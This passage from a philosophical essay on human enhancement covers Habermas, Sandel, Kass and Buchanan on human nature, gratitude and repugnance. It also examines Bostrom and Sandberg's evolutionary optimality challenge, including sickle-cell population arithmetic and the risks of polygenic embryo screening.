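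The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focuses on the relation between parents and the children they design. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he accepts genetic interventions that prevent serious disease because we can assume the future person would consent, but he thinks we cannot assume this for enhancements, which a reasonable person might not want. According to a review of the book in Metapsychology, Habermas thinks that parents who enhance a child treat the future person as a mere object. The child then grows up seeing himself as partly someone else's project and cannot see himself as, in Habermas's phrase, "the undivided author of his own life".

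This matters to people other than the child. Habermas thinks people can take part in moral discussion as equals only if each can see themselves, and everyone else, as the author of their own life. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, he also thinks biotechnology turns what used to be "given" by nature into something people produce. If so, some people would be the makers of others.

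One objection is that nobody chooses their own genes. If a girl who inherited a gift for music by chance can be the author of her life, it is hard to see why a girl whose parents selected the same gift cannot. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* makes the related objection that many earlier decisions have shaped our bodies and minds. Parents choose their children's first language and early schooling, and often their religion. Higher intelligence would presumably also give a child more lives to choose from.

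Habermas answers that the parents' intentions make the difference. Nobody plans the result of the genetic lottery, but the second girl's parents did have a plan for her. She can reject that plan but cannot undo its effect on her genome, whereas a child whose parents make her practise the piano can argue with them and eventually stop.

This argument has some force, because we resent being manipulated in a way that we don't resent bad luck. But upbringing can be irreversible too, and a girl with engineered musical talent can still refuse to play. For such reasons, critics say Habermas exaggerates the influence of genes. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they misread his argument as a claim about empirical conditions and about means and ends. If Wienmeister is right, evidence that genes have only a modest influence would not refute Habermas, because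 his objection would concern the designer's relationship to the person designed.

Even so, the problem would depend on what the parents choose. Parents who set out to make their child a concert pianist are deciding part of her life for her, but it is hard to say the same of parents who want their child to have a good memory. Once enhancement is available, refusing it is also a decision, and a child who struggles at school could ask her parents why they turned it down.

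Habermas's argument applies poorly to the technique that parents can use today. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes polygenic screening, which predicts the looks, intelligence and health of the children that parents' embryos would become. The parents choose among embryos whose genes combined by chance, so they have not altered anyone, and a different choice would have led to a different child. The child may still feel pressure from the parents' expectations, which will rest on weak evidence. The genes in any one score also affect other traits, many of them unknown, and much of the data comes from people of European ancestry, so the scores are less accurate for others.

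None of this applies to an adult who chooses the therapy for herself. She is the author of the change.

### Can a description of human beings forbid anything?

Critics suspect that all these arguments share a fault. To settle the enhancement debate, an account of human nature has to describe people as they are, since otherwise it is just a moral opinion presented as science. It also has to be true of everyone and strong enough to forbid something. It is hard to meet all three conditions at once. Fukuyama's Factor X is roughly descriptive, but newborn babies have little of it, and a person with enhanced intelligence would have as much of it as anyone. Anderson and Tollefsen's account can forbid a good deal, but largely through claims about embryos and marriage that many people reject. Biology doesn't solve this problem because, as Goldin acknowledges, species shade into one another genetically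 and there is no consensus on where to draw the lines.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives the best-known version of the criticism. He defines human nature as the traits that most mature human beings have, that education and training cannot remove, and that help explain how people behave and how they differ from other animals. On this definition, human nature includes both good and bad traits. Some evolutionary biologists think it includes a tendency to judge outsiders harshly. If we could reduce that tendency, there might be fewer wars, and we would have no reason to keep it just because it is part of human nature.

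In *Human nature and enhancement* (2008), Buchanan also considers the worry that we would lose our standard of what is good if we changed human nature. He compares human nature to a canvas. Painters have to work within the edges of the canvas they have, but that is no reason never to use a different one.

Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, grant Buchanan's conclusion about human nature as he defines it, but argue that his definition relies on another idea without stating it. The definition refers to "mature" human beings, and to apply the word "mature", we need an idea of how life goes for that kind of creature when nothing interrupts it. Groll and Lott call this idea, in our own case, "human form". We can't get such an idea from statistics, since most mayflies die before they become adults, so the typical mayfly never matures. Birds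 near Chernobyl have unusually small brains, and if the radiation had covered the whole Earth, we would say that all birds were stunted, not that mature birds had small brains. "The tiger has four legs" also describes how a kind of creature develops when nothing interferes, and it would still be true if a disease had left every living tiger with three.

They then argue that what is good *for* a creature depends on its form. A mountain stream is good for a salmon and bad for a baby because they are different kinds of creature. If that is right, the fact that something belongs to human form gives us some reason to preserve it.

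Groll and Lott have a point about maturity, and doctors rely on a similar idea when they call a heart defective. It is less clear that we can learn anything new about ethics from human form. Groll and Lott exclude hostility to outsiders from human form because they consider it a *bias*, a misuse of the mind. But that is a moral judgment, and an observer who only recorded how human beings live would have no reason to leave the hostility out. The observer would presumably record having children as well, yet plenty of childless people flourish. We seem to need an idea of what a good human life is before we can say what belongs to human form.

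Groll and Lott's view also offers little support to bioconservatives. They say that, if anything, it modestly supports enhancement. A tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour would be better off if the speed helped it hunt and did not disrupt the rest of its life, and they think the same could be true of people with better eyesight, or even the ability to fly. The therapy for intelligence would presumably be an improvement under the same conditions. They are more hesitant about removing our vulnerability to heartbreak, because it may be inseparable from the capacity to love.

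They do draw a line at radical change. A tiger that could do philosophy would no longer be a tiger, so it makes no sense to say that philosophy would be good for tigers. Likewise, nobody can justify turning human beings into something else by saying that it would be good for *us*. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Goldin discusses, draws a similar line at enhancements that would make us reject our former values, as happens to the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Goldin replies that growing up and religious conversion can do this too.

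Groll and Lott's line is also easier to cross than it looks. They accept that human form could change dramatically over time, like a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and that enhancements could cause some of the change. Each generation could then make a small improvement that was good for it by its own standards, and the descendants might end up as different from us as the philosophical tiger is from a tiger.

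## Objections from gratitude, humility and repugnance

Many people would be uneasy even about an adult who chooses the intelligence therapy for herself, though Habermas's argument does not apply to her. *The Case Against Perfection*, by the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), tries to explain this unease. He thinks the usual worries about safety and unequal access do not explain it, because it would remain if the therapy were harmless and the state paid for it. He also does not rely on fairness in sport, since some athletes have always had better genes than others.

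### Talents as gifts

Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He calls it a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks people with this wish forget that their talents are gifts, meaning that their talents are not wholly their own doing and that not everything in the world is there for us to use as we like.

Sandel argues partly from sport. Baseball fans admire Pete Rose, who had modest natural ability and worked extremely hard, but they also admire Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look easy. If only effort mattered, a mediocre basketball player who trained harder than Michael Jordan would deserve a bigger contract, which Sandel thinks nobody believes. He concludes that sport honours natural talent as well as hard work, and that genetically altered athletes corrupt it.

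Sandel's other example is parenthood. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we do not choose our children, so parents have to learn what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". May thinks parents owe their children both accepting love, which affirms the child as it is, and transforming love, which tries to improve the child. Accepting love alone makes parents indulgent and finally neglectful, while transforming love alone "badgers and finally rejects". Sandel thinks that parents who want to pick a child's traits have let transforming love take over. He makes much the same criticism of parents who push their children through tennis camps and exam coaching, and he doesn't think choosing traits genetically is much worse.

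Sandel makes two claims when he writes that the drive to mastery "misses and may even destroy" our appreciation of gifts. The first is about attitude. A woman who wants the therapy already has the wrong view of her talents, whatever happens to her afterwards. The second is a prediction about what would happen to everyone if enhancement became routine. Kudlek (2021) explains in *Is human enhancement intrinsically bad?* that Buchanan separates these two worries in general terms, as the worry that pursuing enhancement *indicates* bad character and the worry that it will *result* in worse character.

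Sandel predicts that enhancement would weaken humility and solidarity and make people responsible for more. Parents who could specify their children's traits would lose practice in living with what they had not chosen. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and one day he might blame the player for being too short. On some professional teams, players who take the field without stimulants are already criticized for "playing naked". Successful people might also stop sharing. Sandel thinks they owe something to others because their talents came to them by luck, and people who believed they had made themselves would not feel this obligation. He compares this to insurance, where healthy people pay for sick people because nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. If genetic tests could tell them, the healthy would leave the pool.

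### Does wanting mastery make an act wrong?

Frances Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, asks whether people who seek enhancement really want mastery, and whether wanting it would make their actions wrong. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, explains that Kamm's answer depends on how a person wants mastery. Someone may want it only as a means. A woman who has the therapy to do better research cares about the research, so she values something outside her own will. Someone else may want mastery for its own sake but also want other things, and she can still be glad of good things she did nothing to bring about.

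That leaves the person who cares only about mastery. Kamm imagines a scientist who is looking for a cure for congenital blindness purely to gain power over nature. We may not admire him, but he does nothing wrong by looking for the cure. The cure is a therapy, which Sandel approves of, but the example is about whether a bad motive is enough to make an act wrong. If it isn't enough in medicine, it is hard to see why it would be enough elsewhere.

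Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* presents a harder case for Sandel. A man called Smith uses biomedical means to give himself better motives. Douglas grants that Smith, like anyone who chooses enhancement, is to some extent unwilling to accept himself as he is. But Smith may simply believe that he ought to behave better, and Douglas doubts that Smith's unwillingness gives him any reason to refrain. We think well of a father who resolves to stop shouting at his children, although the same unwillingness moves him.

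Sandel replied to Kamm in the 2007 book that grew out of his essay. According to Kurtulmuş, Sandel denied claiming that everyone who uses enhancement wants mastery, or that such a motive outweighs any good result. He objected to enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". He feared that it would spoil valuable practices such as parenting and sport, and that people would change themselves to fit the world when they should be changing the world.

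Sandel's fear for parenting and sport is also a prediction. Kurtulmuş answers that we can weigh the predicted harm against the benefits, as long as we don't define either too narrowly. Even parents with perfect control over a child's genes would not have perfect control over the child, so they would still have plenty of occasions for humility. Sandel also predicts that enhancement would weaken solidarity, though he admits this is speculative. But a child whose parents selected her talents did not choose them herself, so from her point of view they are as much a matter of luck as ever. A child whose parents refused the enhancement is unlucky in the same way. Solidarity would be at more risk among adults, who might say that a neighbour who turned down a free therapy had only himself to blame.

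The insurance comparison is also weak because the pool breaks up when people can predict their own risks, which does not require enhancement. Governments can stop insurers from using the predictions, and Sandel mentions that the US Senate had recently voted to do this.

He is probably right that responsibility would grow, but it has also grown with medicine. The measles vaccine made parents responsible for whether their children caught measles, and few of them would give up the vaccine to be rid of that burden.

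### A gift without a giver

In *Mastery Without Mystery*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) criticises the attitude that Sandel recommends. Sandel says that the sense of life as a gift is partly religious but "reaches beyond religion". Kahane thinks it does not make sense without religion. If a speaker cancels at the last minute, the cancellation is unbidden for the organisers, although somebody chose it. Events that nobody chose are unbidden in a stronger sense. If God exists, nothing is unbidden in the stronger sense, and believers can have a reason to leave things to chance. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry, because its members thought the lots expressed God's will. If God does not exist, there is nobody to thank for a child's genes, and whatever we leave to chance we leave to a process without any purpose. A parent who cares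 how her child's life goes, and who could safely improve its prospects, then needs some other reason to hold back.

Anantharaman (2025), in *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism*, argues that if our abilities are a gift, whether we may alter them depends on who gave them to us. If our parents did, they could presumably alter them, and if society did, voters could decide who gets which enhancement. Only a gift from God would be off limits to everyone, and only under some theologies. Many Hindus and Buddhists, for example, believe that the abilities a person is born with result from actions in earlier lives, and an enhanced body could result from those actions too.

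Even if God gave us our abilities, that would not settle whether enhancing them is ungrateful. Someone who inherits a garden can plant more in it without insulting the person who left it. Sandel says that athletes and artists have a duty to develop their gifts, so he accepts that a grateful person may improve on what she received.

Leon Kass shares Sandel's dislike of enhancement, but points out in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003) that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so the fact that something is given cannot tell us whether to accept it, improve it or fight it. Sandel allows medicine because healing a child honours nature by letting the child's natural capacities flourish. But the disease is as natural as the capacities, so he needs a view about which parts of nature are good. Natural law thinkers defend such a view openly, while Sandel argues as if he didn't need one. Kass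 concludes that the "given" can guide us only if something in human nature is precious for some reason beyond being given.

A modest form of Sandel's attitude doesn't require that anyone gave us our genes. Nobody earned their genes, and people who remember this may well be less conceited. Kahane also agrees that a person should appreciate things that resist her will, and compares someone who doesn't to a spoiled child. But he denies that unpredictable genes are the best way to learn this. Parents learn it from a child's developing will, scientists from their experiments, and monks and nuns without having children. If chance in reproduction were so valuable, we could increase it by assigning spouses by lottery, or by making contraception compulsory but randomly faulty. Nobody wants this, which suggests that critics of enhancement are attached to the amount of chance they are used to.

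Kahane also accuses these critics of a drive to mastery of their own, since they want to control technology and other people's choices. This is less convincing, because anyone who supports a law wants to control something, and wanting to ban dumping in a river, for example, does not show a love of power.

### The wisdom of repugnance

Kass is best known for defending objections that rest on repugnance alone, without the kind of reason that an appeal to gratitude offers. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult, Kass (1998) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that governments should ban human cloning. He admits that "revulsion is not an argument", but thinks that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He argues that few people could adequately justify their horror at incest between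 a father and a consenting adult daughter, or at the mutilation of a corpse, and that we don't trust them any less for being unable to. We would be more suspicious of someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding. Kass puts cloning in this group and concludes that the burden of proof falls entirely on those who would dismiss the revulsion as timidity or superstition.

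Leon Kass is right that people can know things they cannot justify. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. But we trust their judgments because we have ways of checking them, and it isn't obvious how to check a feeling of repugnance.

Critics reply that many of those who condemned interracial marriage and homosexuality as unnatural also felt revulsion at them. Kahane adds that Goethe feared that eyeglasses would corrupt relations between people. These feelings presumably seemed as wise to the people who had them as revulsion at cloning seems to Kass. Many readers will find more examples in Kass's own essay, where he regrets the influence of feminism and the gay rights movement on ideas about sex, and suggests that parents arguably harm children by "bringing them into being as bastards". These examples show that a strong and widespread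 feeling can be nothing more than prejudice. They don't prove that revulsion at cloning is mistaken, and we would need evidence to know how often such feelings turn out to be right.

Kass grants that people now accept some things that once repelled them, but adds that this is "not always for the better", and quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that "man gets used to everything". People do get used to terrible things. But if lasting revulsion is a sign of wisdom and fading revulsion is a sign of corruption, neither could show that the revulsion was mistaken, so we have to look at the reasons instead.

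Kass does offer some reasons against cloning. He argues that any early attempt to clone a person would be a reckless experiment on the child, since the team that made Dolly transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. He also argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give the cloners a kind of despotism over the cloned. These reasons would be just as strong or weak if nobody felt revulsion. The rest of his case depends on the claim that sexual reproduction has a deep meaning. Anantharaman objects that this argument assumes sex has a single built-in purpose, which is hard to defend without religious or other contested doctrines.

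Kass reports a good challenge from a friend, who asked whether we would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and somebody then invented sex. Kass answers that human life would be impossible without sex, because only sexual animals reach out to others of their kind, and love and society grow from this. Whatever we think of the biology, he is praising sex for what it brings us. If asexual reproduction had brought us love and society, we could defend it in the same way.

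### Artificial means

Kass later gave up the simplest appeal to nature, which objects to enhancement because its means are artificial. He writes that people who make this objection are "not thinking very hard". Human beings have improved their lives by artificial means since "the needle and the fig leaf", and doctors use drugs, surgery and implants to heal. If we welcome artificial means in healing, he argues, their artificiality can't be what upsets us when people use them to become better than well. He accepts that a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand is not cheating, because the surgeon's skill does not come from the drug.

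Kass proposes that the means of enhancement should make sense to the person they change. Someone who becomes braver by facing frightening things can understand how facing them changed her. A drug that removes her fear works without any such understanding, and Kass doubts that it gives her courage. Similarly, a person can understand why good news improves her mood, but if a pill improves it, she could give no reason for feeling better.

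This is a better objection, and it doesn't have to assume that nature is good. It is strongest against drugs that change how people feel about the world when the world has not changed. It is much weaker against the intelligence therapy, since a patient who goes on to learn Greek still learns it by studying. It also doesn't count against Vera's love for her chatbot, which grew out of conversations she could follow. Natural changes often fail the same test. Adolescence changes people's moods and desires through hormones that few teenagers understand, and this doesn't make their first loves any less their own.

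### A claim about character

Part of Sandel's objection survives these replies as a claim about character. Some parents love their children only conditionally, and some people can't leave anything alone, especially themselves. These are faults, and would be even if there were nothing good about nature. Suppose a clinic makes a mistake, and parents who ordered a musical daughter get one who is tone-deaf. They need as much openness to the unbidden as any other parents, even though a laboratory chose her genes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a related attitude, respect for and joy in what is other than oneself, in his writing on AI.

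Sandel's worry about people who change themselves to fit the world holds up in the same way. He notes that American regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children whose predicted adult height was in the lowest one per cent. The hormone may spare a short boy some teasing, but it does nothing about the people who tease. Kurtulmuş goes further, arguing that nobody could be unconditionally open to every possible enhancement and still be a person. A man who would trade any of his traits or convictions for whatever the job market currently rewards has nothing left that he is trying to improve.

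Such faults belong to people, though, and people with very different motives can use the same technology. One woman might have the intelligence therapy because she can't bear to come second, and another because she wants to work on malaria. Kahane argues that if the trouble is shallow values, we should try to change the values and leave the technology alone. The first woman's motive would give a friend good reason to talk to her about it, but it would not give her doctor a reason to refuse the therapy.

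## What evolution and ecology give reason to expect

So far we have assumed that the gene therapy for intelligence is harmless. We can't assume this about real therapies, so the appeal to naturalness applies to them as a call for caution. It rests on the suspicion that such interventions often do unforeseen harm.

The usual case for being suspicious of enhancement is that evolved bodies are very complicated and we understand them poorly. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, take this case seriously although both favour enhancement. Improving even a motorcycle takes a fair understanding of how it works, and a brain is far more complicated. Doctors often fail even at repair, which looks easier because it only requires finding what has broken. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, and estimates that medical treatment causes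 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. Health authorities have recommended drugs and diets based on large trials and later found them harmful. Enhancements usually have weaker evidence behind them, and a healthy patient has more to lose than a sick one.

*Human Nature is Here to Stay*, in The New Atlantis, draws a different conclusion from the same complexity. It argues that our evolved bodies, brains and desires resist technological manipulation, so enthusiasts and critics have both exaggerated what biotechnology can do. On that view the therapy would probably do very little. Both views generalise about all interventions, but some interventions plainly work, so we need a way to tell which ones deserve suspicion.

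### Why are we not already like that?

In 1929, the English essayist G. K. Chesterton described a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and to come back when he can say what the fence is for. Only then might he be allowed to destroy it. People now call this principle Chesterton's fence.

Bostrom and Sandberg apply a similar idea to the body in what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a proposed enhancement would be beneficial, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare evolution to a surpassingly great engineer and ask how we could hope to improve on its work. The comparison is meant to show where it fails. A mediocre mechanic can improve a great engineer's car by fitting winter tyres if the owner has moved somewhere icy (altered tradeoffs), by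 using a tool the engineer never had (evolutionary incapacity), or by turning the car into a rain collector if the owner wants rainwater (value discordance). A proposed enhancement can meet the challenge in the same three ways.

### Altered tradeoffs

Our ancestors lived mostly as hunter-gatherers, and a trait with serious drawbacks for them may have only minor ones for us. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy was a serious disadvantage. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have more food than they need, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. So if the therapy made people cleverer by making their brains burn more calories, it would pass the test, because we could explain why the change used to be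 harmful overall and is now beneficial.

Drugs that keep people awake, such as modafinil, seem to offer a similar benefit, since people with plenty of food could manage with less sleep if it did nothing except save energy. But sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, and plentiful food may do nothing to replace them. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which revises the argument, therefore advises caution about such drugs. If we don't know everything sleep does, we can't be confident that the tradeoff has changed in our favour.

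### Evolutionary incapacity

Other traits would have helped our ancestors, but natural selection could not produce them, or has not done so yet.

Evolution cannot produce some beneficial traits. No organism seems able to make diamond or a solid piece of metal, which would explain why we lack diamond teeth and titanium bones. Anyone who explains a missing trait this way also has to show that evolution could not have produced the same benefit by another route. A memory drug may contain a molecule that no cell could make, but if a small change in the brain's own chemistry would have the same effect, we still don't know why that change didn't evolve.

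Natural selection also works by small steps, and it can't favor a harmful change for the sake of a later benefit. A species can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, where any small change makes things worse even though a large one might make things better. The appendix may be an example. Before surgery and antibiotics, appendicitis often killed people young, so our ancestors might have done better with no appendix. But a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so people partway to having none would have been worse off, a problem surgery avoids by removing the whole appendix at once.

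Sickle-cell anaemia involves a different kind of trap, and simple arithmetic shows how it works. Everyone inherits two copies of a certain haemoglobin gene. One copy of its sickle-cell version helps protect against malaria, while two copies cause a severe and sometimes fatal blood disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a malarial region people with one sickle copy have the most surviving children. People with none have 10 per cent fewer, because of malaria, and people with two have 90 per cent fewer, because of anaemia. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are the sickle version. A sickle copy finds itself paired with another sickle copy in a fraction *q* of cases, so its average loss is 0.9*q*. A normal copy is paired with another normal copy in a fraction 1 − *q* of cases, so its average loss is 0.1(1 − *q*). Whichever version loses less becomes more common, and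 the change stops when the losses are equal:

0.9*q* = 0.1(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10 per cent.

| Sickle copies | Share of births | Cost in surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 10% |
| One | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% | None |
| Two | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 90% |

In some regions with malaria, one baby in a hundred is born with sickle-cell disease, and natural selection keeps the rate from falling. It would be better if everyone there had exactly one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria without causing the disease. But a population cannot stay like that, because when both parents have one copy, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two and a one-in-four chance of inheriting none. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that doctors could test embryos and choose those with exactly one copy. Where there is no malaria, it would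 be simpler to choose embryos with none.

A rarer version of the same gene, called HbC, protects people who have two copies of it against malaria without giving them sickle-cell anaemia. But it is harmful in combination with either of the more common versions, and people who inherit a rare version nearly always inherit a common one with it. So HbC stays rare, even though a population in which everyone had two copies might do very well.

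Finally, natural selection is slow. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy because their bodies stop making enough of the enzyme lactase. Selection for keeping this ability began only when adults started drinking milk, in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35 per cent of the world's adults now have it. A lactase pill easily passes the challenge because we know the ability is useful and has not had time to spread to everyone.

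To show how slowly natural selection can work, Bostrom and colleagues say that a recessive mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to go from 0.01 per cent of a population to 50 per cent. That figure is right for a mutation that gives the advantage with each copy, because the ratio of the new version to the old one then grows by 0.1 per cent a generation and takes about 9,200 generations to rise from 1 to 9,999 to equality. A truly recessive mutation helps only people who have two copies, and at the start that is one person in a hundred million, so it would need about ten million generations. Correcting the mistake strengthens their point that selection can be slow.

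### Value discordance

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, but people want other things as well. Contraceptives give people control over their fertility, which most of them value. They pass the test of whether we can explain why evolution did not provide the same benefit, because selection would obviously not favour an ability to switch off fertility.

Bostrom and colleagues add that, for this answer to work, we must be able to say how the new trait would have reduced our ancestors' fitness, and must find that effect acceptable. Wanting something besides children is not enough. A better memory, for example, sounds useful for survival, so valuing memory for other reasons doesn't explain why we didn't evolve a better one. It must have had some drawback, which we might dislike too. Mice engineered to have better memories, known as "Doogie" mice, are also more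 sensitive to pain.

A drug that made people more compassionate would do better. Our more compassionate ancestors might have spared enemies who later came back to attack them, or helped people who would never repay them. Such behavior put the compassionate person at a disadvantage, but it is much of what we hope for from compassion, so we can see why evolution limited compassion and still want more of it. This doesn't settle whether the drug would be good for the person who took it.

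### What the answers recommend

If we can't think of any plausible reason why we lack a trait, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution, but they allow other evidence to outweigh it, such as a long record of safe use or experiments on animals. If we can explain why we lack the trait, and the explanation suggests that it would be as harmful now as it ever was, we should expect the enhancement to fail or backfire. Rejecting an enhancement for this reason is not status quo bias, which is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

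If several plausible explanations point in different directions, we have to weigh their probabilities. If we have a convincing explanation of why we would lack the trait even if it were good for us, we no longer have a special reason to be suspicious of it. The treatment would still need trials because, like any other drug, it could have side effects.

The verdict on the intelligence therapy depends on how it works. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the view that evolution must already have optimised our brains, so no simple change could improve them, and offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine is a poor one, because it corrects a deficiency and is therefore therapy. Coffee is better, but it raises the same doubt about sleep as modafinil. Huge numbers of people have drunk coffee for centuries,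 which is reassuring evidence of the kind that Bostrom and colleagues would allow, but a new gene therapy has no such record.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy polygenic screening of embryos, a form of genetic selection. Intelligence, height and the risk of many common diseases depend on many genes with small effects, and companies add up these effects to give each embryo a score. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

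Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, choosing the top-scoring embryo over a random one would gain about half of it on average, or seven points, even if the model is right. The model may be wrong, and INFOVATICANA's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports a warning from the ACMG, the American professional body for medical geneticists, that the practice is going ahead without evidence. Ilic's *Embryo testing* (2026) makes a related complaint that the technology now yields more information about embryos than is clinically useful.

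These are doubts about whether screening works. The evolutionary challenge is about whether it would backfire if it did work. Screening has an important advantage over gene therapy here. The embryos' genes combined by chance, so the chosen child is no more of a genetic experiment than her siblings. But the challenge still applies to choosing high scores. If people with high scores have better lives, why has natural selection not already given everyone a high score?

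Diseases of old age usually strike after people have had their children, so natural selection does little to remove the genes that contribute to them, even though we care a lot about our health in the last thirty years of life.

There are several plausible answers for intelligence. One is that the brain needs a lot of energy. Another is that school and office work reward abstract reasoning more than hunting and gathering did. A third is that intelligence results from tiny effects of hundreds of genes, according to American Mensa, the high-IQ society. A gene variant that added a tenth of an IQ point would presumably have given its carriers much less than a 0.1 per cent reproductive advantage, and even a variant with a 0.1 per cent advantage would take thousands of generations to spread. So plenty of slightly unhelpful variants should still be around, and choosing an embryo with fewer of them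 doesn't require us to be cleverer than evolution.

But some harmful variants may be common because they also do something useful. Biologists call a gene that affects several traits pleiotropic. A well-known example is the ε4 variant of the APOE gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. Parents who choose an embryo without ε4 give up little in a city with clean water, but they might give up a lot where diarrhoea still kills many children. Bostrom and colleagues imagine giving people the variant for childhood and silencing it later. Embryo screening can't do that, because the child keeps the same genes for life.

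Intelligence scores raise the same issue. Large genetic studies have found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease but a somewhat higher risk of autism. Suppose that choosing the highest-scoring embryo raises the child's inherited liability to some illness by a tenth of a standard deviation. If 1 per cent of people get the illness, the child's risk rises to about 1.3 per cent. This increase in risk is real but modest, and parents could weigh it against the benefit. They could also screen for the illness, but the embryo that scores best on one trait will rarely score best on the others, so each extra requirement reduces the gain from the rest.

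This reassurance does not extend to editing. Changing hundreds of variants in one embryo would produce combinations that parents do not ordinarily produce. Changes that are harmless individually might be harmful together, and there would be no population of similar people in which to check.

Screening could also go wrong in a way that the challenge is not designed to detect. Peahens prefer males with extravagant tails, so a peacock that gave up his tail alone would lose his chance to breed, although the species would probably do better if all males had smaller tails. Height may be similar. If being tall helps mainly because other people are shorter, parents who all choose tall embryos will give none of their children an advantage, and everyone will need larger furniture. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, criticises embryo-screening companies such as Herasight for pressing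 parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This criticism applies to competition for places at Harvard, but it is weaker for intelligence, since a world with more clever people would presumably also have more vaccines.

### The master engineer

Philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think evolution gets too much credit throughout the debate. Their paper *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011) attacks what they call the master engineer analogy, the idea that natural selection produces functionally and morally optimal designs. Buchanan has accused opponents of enhancement of seeing a human being as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". Locke (2020) reports in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* that Powell and Buchanan list a dozen deficiencies of evolution, including that it produces many poor designs and favours survival over the best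 result.

*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* discusses one of Buchanan's examples, that humans cannot make their own vitamin C. Our ancestors lost the ability about forty million years ago through a random mutation. Chesterton's advice is misleading here because someone built the fence for a reason, while the loss of this ability may have served no purpose.

Powell and Buchanan conclude that deliberate genetic change would be more efficient and reliable than evolution, and morally preferable. In a companion chapter (Powell and Buchanan 2014), they call unassisted evolution "wantonly destructive of life". Natural selection removes a harmful variant when its carriers die or fail to have children, which is partly why wild animals suffer so much. If doctors could remove the same variant without anyone dying, it would be strange to prefer the natural method.

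The 2011 paper also raises two objections to the evolutionary optimality challenge. One is that the challenge, like the master engineer analogy, assumes evolution is much better at design than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method is meant to find the places where evolution falls short. They add that overrating evolution would make the test too strict and cause false alarms, so an enhancement that passed anyway would deserve even more confidence. This is a good reply as far as it goes, but false alarms may leave people without a treatment that would have helped them.

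The other objection is that a trait's evolutionary history is indirect and possibly misleading evidence of what will happen if we change it. Powell and Buchanan would rather study how genes and traits cause one another as a body develops. Even if we knew exactly why a certain level of anxiety helped people on the savannah, we wouldn't know whether a gene that lowers anxiety also affects the heart. Bostrom and colleagues accept that nobody would need their test if we fully understood the biology, and offer it for use until then. But it is easy to invent a plausible story about the savannah, and a false story can let a dangerous enhancement pass the test. Their point about false alarms doesn't cover this kind of error. The test therefore seems more useful for choosing which treatments to study than for deciding which to give to people.

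A blog post in The New Atlantis defends the conservatives against Buchanan. It argues that they don't have to believe in a master engineer, just as they can distrust social engineering without believing that someone designed society perfectly. It also argues that modern genetics gives some support to the idea of a harmonious whole. Many genes have stayed much the same over very long periods, and new traits tend to come from small mutations that alter how these stable genes interact.

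The argument from stable genes is strong where it applies. If a gene has barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, that is probably because most changes to it were harmful, so an editor should expect new changes to be harmful too. But the genes that make some people cleverer or taller than others vary by definition, and healthy people carry each version. The comparison with society is weaker, because people may stop supporting a custom that makes everyone miserable, but a gene that makes its carriers miserable will still spread if they have more children than others.

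Both sides in this dispute recommend some caution. In their chapter, Powell and Buchanan find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for cautionary rules of their own. Powell, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu (2012) warn that biological development puts "sobering limits" on what genetic engineering can achieve. But Powell and Buchanan reject a general presumption against trying.

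### The balance of nature

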